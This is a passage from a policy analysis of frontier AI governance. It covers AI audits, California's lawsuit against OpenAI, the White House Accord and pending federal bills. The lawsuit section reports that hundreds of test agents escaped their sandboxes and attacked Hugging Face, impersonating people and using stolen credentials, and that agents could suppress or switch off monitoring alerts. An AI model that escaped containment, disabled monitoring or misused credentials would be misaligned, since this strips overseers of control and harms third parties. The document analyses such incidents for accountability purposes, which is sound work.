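The Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. Those standards govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports. In finance, a separate set of accounting standards determines what counts as revenue or debt, but nobody has written an equivalent set for AI.

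The auditor's opinion would be more useful if it measured developers against an external standard. Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) notes that assessment against a defined standard can be highly compelling, because the result can trigger required fixes or determine whether a product may be sold. But whoever writes that standard has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and like other precise rules, it would quickly become outdated. Auditing developers against their own frameworks is a reasonable first step because it doesn't require settling these questions, though readers may mistake the result for a safety certificate.

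### Auditing one commitment

Here is an invented but typical commitment: "Before we release a model that reaches our High threshold for cyberattacks, our safety committee will confirm that our safeguards are sufficient to minimise severe harm." An auditor could check most of it from records.

| Words in the commitment | Evidence to ask for | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Before we release" | Release logs and dated committee minutes | The committee met after the launch |
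| "a model that reaches our High threshold" | Test results for every version, including tests the developer abandoned | The developer tested a weaker version |
| "our safety committee will confirm" | The papers each member received, and interviews with them | Members never saw the failed tests |
| "our safeguards" | Filter settings on the live service and in the tests | Somebody loosened a filter later |
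| "sufficient to minimise severe harm" | Records of attempts to defeat the safeguards, with the time and tools allowed | A failure rate, but no agreed pass mark |

Suppose the testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5%, and the committee judged the safeguards sufficient. The auditor could confirm only that the committee knew the figure and followed its procedure. To disagree, the auditor would need a reason why 1.5% is too high, and the framework doesn't provide one.

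Financial auditors also have to interpret words like "sufficient." A bank has to set aside enough money for loans that borrowers won't repay, and its auditor judges whether the amount is adequate. But the auditor has accounting rules for the estimate and long records of how often borrowers default. Nobody has comparable records of how often a 1.5% failure rate leads to a serious cyberattack.

The developer could write a pass mark into the framework, such as no more than two successes in 200 attempts. The auditor would then report a clear deviation. However, staff would have a reason to choose less skilled testers next time. A weaker remedy is to make the committee write down why it found the safeguards sufficient, so the auditor can at least compare the reasons with the evidence.

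Sometimes the auditor would have to interpret the commitment before testing anything. OpenAI and its critics, for example, disagreed about whether a safeguard applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor would have had no legal authority to settle that, but could have asked whether OpenAI recorded its interpretation before the release or adopted it afterwards.

### Who could do the work

Accounting and security assessment firms have the most general auditing experience. A-LIGN, for example, includes a licensed accounting firm registered with the PCAOB, according to its *Privacy Policy*. EY, a large accounting firm, already advises company boards on AI oversight, as in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). Such firms know how to sample records and test whether a control works, but they have less experience with how models behave.

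Specialist evaluators have the opposite strengths. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their four levels. In related work, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Some government testers have also seen internal documents and models' written reasoning, but most evaluators get the same access as an ordinary user.

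Under the Illinois law, an auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore lead an audit and hire specialists for the technical part.

The Act doesn't specify how deep the audit must go. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
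|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests on several versions, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| 2 | Months; logs, staff interviews, repeats of some of the developer's tests | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; full access to all models, with extensive monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
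| 4 | Continuous checks designed to defeat active deception | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. The first level is achievable but doesn't suit the Illinois law, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A compliance audit is mainly meant to find gaps between what a developer wrote and what it did, so Illinois needs something close to the second level. A developer could still hire an auditor for a few weeks and present the result as its annual audit.

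### Criteria on offer

Auditors looking for external criteria can choose from several documents, but none was written for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. The certificate applies to the management system and not to any model, so a developer could hold it, follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

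| Criterion | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Whether a given model is safe |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Accountants' examination of a company's controls, paired with technical tests of AI agents every quarter | Models that the developer uses only internally |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on finding and handling risks | Any pass mark |
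| AEF-1 | How evaluators should work, including their independence and access | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |

An Illinois auditor could use ISO/IEC 42001 for the part of the report on internal controls. It wouldn't help with the word "sufficient".

### Independence and accreditation

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor may also sell the developer advice. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and can become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The trials with environmental auditors suggest that this dependence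 matters, since the auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from government funds. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors before the industry grows much larger.

Some auditing executives want stricter rules for their own trade. They were responding to the White House Accord, under which six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Desai (*Schellman CEO*, 2026) objects that the Accord doesn't define who may do the work or what independence means, so two developers could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with Patrick Sullivan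 of A-LIGN, adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Schellman and A-LIGN both sell these services. Compulsory accreditation could favour firms that already hold similar credentials and keep out newer specialists. A ban on firms auditing controls they helped design would be less convenient for the two companies, and Desai raises this conflict of interest as a concern. The argument is sound, but the commercial interest is a good reason not to let existing firms write the entry requirements.

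Proposals differ on who should accredit auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with power to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. The European think tank interface would have the EU's AI Office accredit them. According to the Transparency Coalition, California legislators passed measures this year to develop standards for auditors and bar unregistered ones, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but has no register of auditors and no body to approve them.

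### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Cost is a weak objection to the Illinois law as written, because the law covers only companies that can afford a $1 million audit. Desai's worry that expensive audits could exclude smaller firms would apply if a state extended the requirement to them. But the price does weaken enforcement, because the maximum fine for a first skipped audit is about what a thorough audit costs.

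Confidentiality is a more serious problem. An auditor with several clients learns the secrets of competing companies, and a leak of security details could help someone steal a model. Companies planning a merger already protect sensitive files with "clean rooms", where a separate team studies them under strict controls. The Illinois restrictions on notes and copies also protect confidentiality, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

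The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues that the right mix of outside assessment depends partly on how close a model is to a dangerous threshold and how much expertise the company has in-house. This approach would put scarce experts where the danger is greatest, but would also leave the decision with the developer.

Experts are scarce. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that AI assurance, the general name for such checks, was fragmented and largely ad hoc. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills, quality and access to information among the market's main problems. Many people who understand frontier models also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar an audit's leader from holding shares in the audited company, but would let other team members who hold shares take part if they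 disclose them.

The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to its independence. To stay below 15%, a firm that audits only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees. If the law covered a dozen developers, only one such firm could meet the limit. A large accounting firm could meet it easily because it has thousands of other clients, so a strict independence rule would favour the firms with the least experience of frontier models.

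Liability involves a similar trade-off. Without it, an auditor that approves a bad framework risks little more than its reputation. But a small evaluator that one lawsuit could ruin might refuse to examine the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, as long as the auditor and the developer don't both escape responsibility for the same harm.

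## California's suit against OpenAI: older law applied to safety statements

The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold for an incident report, but it still led to a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when about 700 agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) reached the open internet and attacked the site for roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

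On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

### The two laws in the complaint

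Bonta relies on section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law, and on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Neither mentions AI, and the nuisance provisions date from 1872.

| | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, affecting a community or a considerable number of people, which the defendant caused |
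| Does it matter what the company said? | Yes, for the fraudulent kind | No |
| What a court can order | A change of practice, up to $2,500 per violation, and the return of money | Abatement, meaning that the defendant must end the nuisance and may have to pay for the repair |

The state alleges all three kinds of unfair competition, though it needs to prove only one. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks down the claims.

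A practice is "unlawful" under section 17200 if it breaks some other law, so a claim can rest on standards set elsewhere. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes an earlier case in which people suing OpenAI argued that ChatGPT was in effect practising psychotherapy without a licence. Bonta relies on nuisance law, so proving a nuisance would also help to prove unfair competition.

A practice is "fraudulent" here if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on its statements or lost money. Bonta also counts deception by the agents, such as impersonating people and using stolen credentials, as fraudulent. This claim is bolder because OpenAI didn't tell the agents to do these things.

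"Unfair" is the least precisely defined of the three, and California's courts have used more than one test for it. In this suit, it means developing highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the maximum would be $400,000 for the two defendants combined. If it instead counted one violation for each Californian who read a misleading safety page, and a million had, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted deceptive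 communications one by one.

If Bonta wins, the court orders may matter more than the money, because a judge will have to say what OpenAI must do differently. That means writing or adopting a technical standard for test environments. The standard would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would read it closely.

### How a voluntary promise becomes a legal claim

The complaint's opening describes four kinds of assurance from OpenAI and sets the state's version of events against them.

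| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | The state's version |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from the victim |
| Its sandboxes, or sealed test environments, were strong enough to stop models breaking out and causing damage | Hundreds of agents got out |
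| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed protections during training and experiments, and broke its own internal policies |

Nobody had forced OpenAI to reassure the public about its sandboxes. A company that says nothing about them is in a different legal position from one that says they are secure, and the state's argument about that one assurance would run roughly like this:

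1. OpenAI published the statement while running a business, so section 17200 applies to it.
2. The statement was specific enough to be true or false. "We care deeply about safety" would fail here, while "our test agents cannot reach the internet" would pass easily.
3. It was untrue or misleading when OpenAI made it. Logs, internal warnings and earlier escapes could show this.
4. Reasonable members of its audience were likely to be misled. A business deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its data might well care whether the company can contain its own software.
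5. The court can then impose penalties and order OpenAI to stop making the claim, or to make it true.

The third step is the most demanding, because an escape in July doesn't prove that a statement from the previous year was false. OpenAI's safeguards could have worked when the company described them and failed later against more capable agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the complaint lists incidents before the attack, including one at RubyGems, a repository of software code, and another in which agents got administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. The dates will matter a great deal, since each assurance has to be compared with what was happening when OpenAI gave it.

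Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This supports the claim that the danger continues, but it would show that an older promise of robust monitoring was misleading only if the weakness existed when OpenAI made it.

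The incident reports could become another example. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, according to Xinhua. If it presented the 27 as the full list, the omission would make the list deceptive even if every entry were accurate, but it may have misled nobody if it presented them as a selection.

### Where is SB 53?

SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements had been in force for more than ten months when Bonta sued. Yet the complaint's caption cites only the two older laws, and Vinyas's list of the claims doesn't include SB 53 either. The state could still amend the complaint to add an SB 53 claim.

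The absence of an SB 53 claim is surprising, because the allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies resembles the breach that SB 53 was written to punish. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the state could seek up to $1 million per violation instead of $2,500.

Bonta may have left out a claim under SB 53 for several reasons. The attack was far too small to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, so a reassuring statement about an ordinary sandbox may fall outside the Act. SB 53 also excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and OpenAI had conceded in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that its framework was ambiguous. Finally, the remedy under SB 53 is a penalty, while Bonta mainly wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works.

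The state apparently preferred an older law to SB 53, the disclosure law, in its first big case against a frontier developer. SB 53 may turn out to be better at getting companies to make promises than at punishing those that break them. It can still help enforcement, because a framework that it forces a company to publish is also a public statement, which the state can use as evidence under section 17200.

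Older law also gave the state a way to investigate. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a developer, but Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The state learned of more than 80 incidents, but it complains that OpenAI otherwise sent "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. Now that it has sued, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over more.

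### OpenAI's reply and the state's difficulties

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. According to Bot Mutiny's digest of press coverage, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), he also said most incidents were of low severity with little or no impact. OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court by 17 November.

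The point about other labs is fair as a complaint about politics, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their own models. But it could backfire as a legal defence, because if every lab knew that models might escape, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that this escape was unforeseeable.

OpenAI has better arguments about the wording of its statements. Courts generally treat a company's vague praise of its own product as sales talk that no sensible reader takes literally, and "robust" and "appropriate" could well fall into that category. Statements about the future are also hard to challenge, because a plan can fail even if the company sincerely meant to carry it out. The state would have its strongest case against descriptions of existing conditions, such as a claim of constant oversight.

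Since 2004, private parties suing under section 17200 have had to show that they lost money or property. The Attorney General doesn't have to meet this requirement, but it could be a problem for the four non-profits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law on 12 November, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Returning customers' money is a harder remedy for the Attorney General to justify, because somebody who pays for ChatGPT probably wants a chatbot and has never thought about OpenAI's research sandboxes.

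The nuisance claim is more uncertain because a typical public nuisance is a blocked road or a factory that poisons a river, while the July attack mainly harmed one private company, which could sue for itself. The state argues that the danger extends to any system connected to the internet, and that governments and businesses shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. It points to other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

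Courts disagree about extending nuisance law to modern products. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting the use of lead paint in homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product.

California's case against OpenAI has an advantage over the paint and pill cases. Those products did their damage after customers had bought them, whereas OpenAI was running these agents itself, on its own computers, which looks more like a factory polluting a river. The state may therefore find it harder to show that the interference affected the public, and not just a number of separate victims, than to apply the law to software.

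OpenAI could also argue that there is nothing left to abate. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in August the company promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. A judge might accept this argument, or might make the promises binding by writing them into a court order. Either way, the promises are new public statements that the state can test.

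### Product liability in Florida and Europe

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. The Florida Attorney General also alleges deception and a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

Two of Florida's ten counts concern product liability, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes them as the most consequential. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. The claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so a company can't avoid it by promising less. Florida has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product and that this one is defective. McGuireWoods described such claims in December 2025 as "untested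 theories".

The EU has settled the first question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people have to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not carelessness. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered, or if the company fails to disclose evidence after a proper court order. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Injured people as well as regulators can therefore use a technical requirement against a company.

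The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates individuals, not companies. It also doesn't hold a developer liable for a product that the developer never put on the market or into service, and the July agents were running on experimental models.

### Can general law replace new statutes?

The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for relying on general law. SB 53 has thresholds for computing power, revenue and the number of casualties, and the attack fell short of one of them. Section 17200 has no such thresholds, so it applies to start-ups as well as to OpenAI, and nobody had to amend it when chatbots turned into agents. Other states have used their own laws in similar ways. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over harm to children and other users (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

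Those eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but the states filed them separately, so eight courts may reach different conclusions about the same conduct. A developer could wait years to learn what the law requires of it. General law is also slow, and courts usually enforce it only after someone has been harmed. Bonta sued four months after the attack. An injunction can prevent a repetition, but a court can do little about a disaster that has already happened.

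Like SB 53, deception law gives companies a reason to make vague promises. After this suit, a careful lawyer would replace "constant oversight" on the safety page with "takes steps to monitor". The nuisance and unfairness claims partly offset this because they concern what a company does. But they require a judge to decide how much containment is enough. AI has no accepted standard for that, and courts applying general law can enforce an existing safety standard much more easily than they can create one. The judge would have to rely on expert witnesses, other labs' practices and OpenAI's own policies.

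Section 17200 also can't force a company to disclose anything. A developer that publishes nothing about its sandboxes has made no false statement about them. A disclosure statute is hard to replace here, but it could be short. If California required developers to publish whether their test agents can reach the internet, who monitors them and how often they have escaped, section 17200 could be used against false statements.

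## The White House Accord and Australia's turn from voluntary to binding rules

California's judges and prosecutors are working without a federal standard for frontier AI. The main federal response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Australia had also relied on voluntary guidance, but in November it announced it would make safety duties compulsory.

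### The four layers

The Accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the ones Stan lists.

| Layer | Its job | Date agreed in December |
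|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December |
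| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers | Aim to meet by 31 January |

Large banks are organised in much the same way, and the design addresses the risk that a company ignores warnings from its staff. OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company ignored them, according to New York Times reporting that Duball summarises in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A team that reports directly to independent directors would give staff a second way to get such warnings to the top of the company.

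The Accord has no criteria for judging the controls, so weak controls that run smoothly could pass an audit, as a weak framework can in Illinois. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December timetable doesn't change this, because each company writes its own minimum standards. The timetable also sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

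No regulator receives the audit reports, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Duball reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also compared the agreement to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not name any members.

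A company can face legal action for falsely claiming to have met a moral obligation, even though courts cannot enforce the obligation itself. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, a state attorney general could use the kind of deception law that California is using against OpenAI. The federal government seems less likely to act. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims.

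The Accord is at least public, unlike the voluntary framework that AI companies agreed to in August. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how that framework began in June, when Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

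### How companies kept the promises of 2023

The White House had tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, seven AI companies made eight promises on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

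Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

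| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images, or record their origin | 92% |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
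| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for protecting weights come from an inconsistency in the paper. Its text gives Palantir, a data analysis company, no points for this promise, while its detailed results give it all three points. Either way, this promise had the least evidence behind it, and at least ten companies scored zero.

The score for marking content is high partly because many of the companies made no audio or images and got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still better than the average for any other promise.

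Across all 30 indicators, companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. All of the Accord's six signatories but xAI had also made the 2023 promises. Besides OpenAI, these were Anthropic, which scored 80%, Google (77%), Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%).

The scores show that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. The companies may have kept more of their promises than that, because only one of the eight required them to publish anything. A zero can therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Secrecy is reasonable for defences against theft.

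The study also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Every company reported its models' abilities, but a company that sells a model already wants customers to know what it can do. To find an effect, researchers would need to compare practices before and after the signing, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This gap probably reflects which companies build frontier models as much as how seriously they took their promises.

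Some of the promises could hardly be measured. For example, companies agreed to "protect children", and Meta received that point for working with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as sufficient evidence, fit the company's line of business, and require a public progress report, for example after six months. The Accord fits companies' business better than the 2023 text because it covers only companies that train and deploy frontier models. Some of its new deadlines are also easy to verify, such as having an outside auditor by 31 December. But none of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings.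 No one is required to write a progress report either, which would be due at the end of March 2027 on the six-month schedule.

### The argument for leaving it voluntary

Defenders of voluntary standards usually point to speed. The six companies agreed on the four layers at a single White House event and had dates for them about two months later. Congress was much slower. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had already made the House's earlier AI report obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive".

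The administration also argues that outsiders lack the companies' expertise. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. A voluntary text is also easy to revise. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord a start and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

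The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more reserved. Londono (2026) writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Accord offers a path towards self-regulation and is "in many ways a positive step", but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the 2023 promises, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk.

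Critics reply that expertise was never the main problem. OpenAI's staff knew enough to warn about security, and the company went ahead anyway. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation. He also wants to change the race between developers, which he blames for unsafe decisions. Voluntary promises do little about that race, because a company that spends months fixing its controls still falls behind one that only hires an auditor by the deadline.

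The argument that voluntary standards are faster holds better for agreeing on a text than for carrying it out. Companies also signed the 2023 promises quickly, but at the end of 2024 there was no public evidence that they had acted on about half of them. Voluntary standards probably work best as a trial for later law. The four layers could serve as such a trial if companies published enough for legislators to learn from the results.

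### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. They drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Restrepo (2026) sets out its main provisions in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. It starts from the same computing threshold as California and places heavier duties on bigger developers:

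- large developers would write, publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents
- the very largest would also hire licensed outside organisations for continuing assessments
- an under secretary in the Department of Commerce would license those organisations and set minimum requirements for frameworks
- the same official could change the computing threshold by rule

The last two items would address minimum standards, the approval of auditors and outdated thresholds, where California and Illinois left gaps. If the Department of Commerce wrote demanding rules under the bill, a developer could no longer satisfy the law just by keeping vague promises. Whether the department wrote such rules would depend on its staff and on the administration in office.

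The Hugging Face attack soon exposed a gap in the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI models to the bill and pressed for a committee vote in September, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November. They would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and Trump still opposed federal AI safety legislation at the time of the Accord.

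### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a different bill, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes the bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

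The draft also makes it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The Department of Commerce would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

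There is good reason to involve a court, because a government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. Judicial review protects against this, but it would protect just as well if the judge weighed both kinds of harm, so the concern about political abuse doesn't justify the one-sided test.

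Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures, and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints.

### Overriding the states

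Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but would leave laws on child safety and some other subjects in place. Anthropic's draft goes further and is written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The case for preemption is that a model is the same product in every state. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national rules in place of a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But so far the three state laws on frontier models share most of their content, and a developer can handle their different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one. The case for preemption will become stronger if more states write rules that conflict, such as requiring different tests for the same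 danger.

The argument against federal preemption is that the states acted first and can act again, whereas only Congress could fix a federal law that displaced theirs and then went out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let officials update the requirements, but Anthropic's draft would never let the Department of Commerce set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, argues that a law that preempts the states should at least create a federal system that can change over time. That seems to be the right test. Replacing state laws with a flexible federal regulator could be worthwhile, but Anthropic's draft would replace them with fixed requirements.

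The administration has also looked for a way to act without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The legal basis for such a standard is doubtful because an agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and the FCC's powers concern communications such as telephone, broadcasting and cable.

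### Australia changes course

Australia tried the voluntary approach for longer and with more detailed guidance. In September 2024 its government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which listed ten "guardrails", such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for organisations that build or use AI. On the same day the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. Nine of the ten were nearly identical in both documents. The tenth was consultation with affected people in the voluntary standard and an assessment to certify compliance in the mandatory proposal.

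In October 2025, the National AI Centre condensed the voluntary standard into six practices. That December, the government's National AI Plan dropped the proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws instead.

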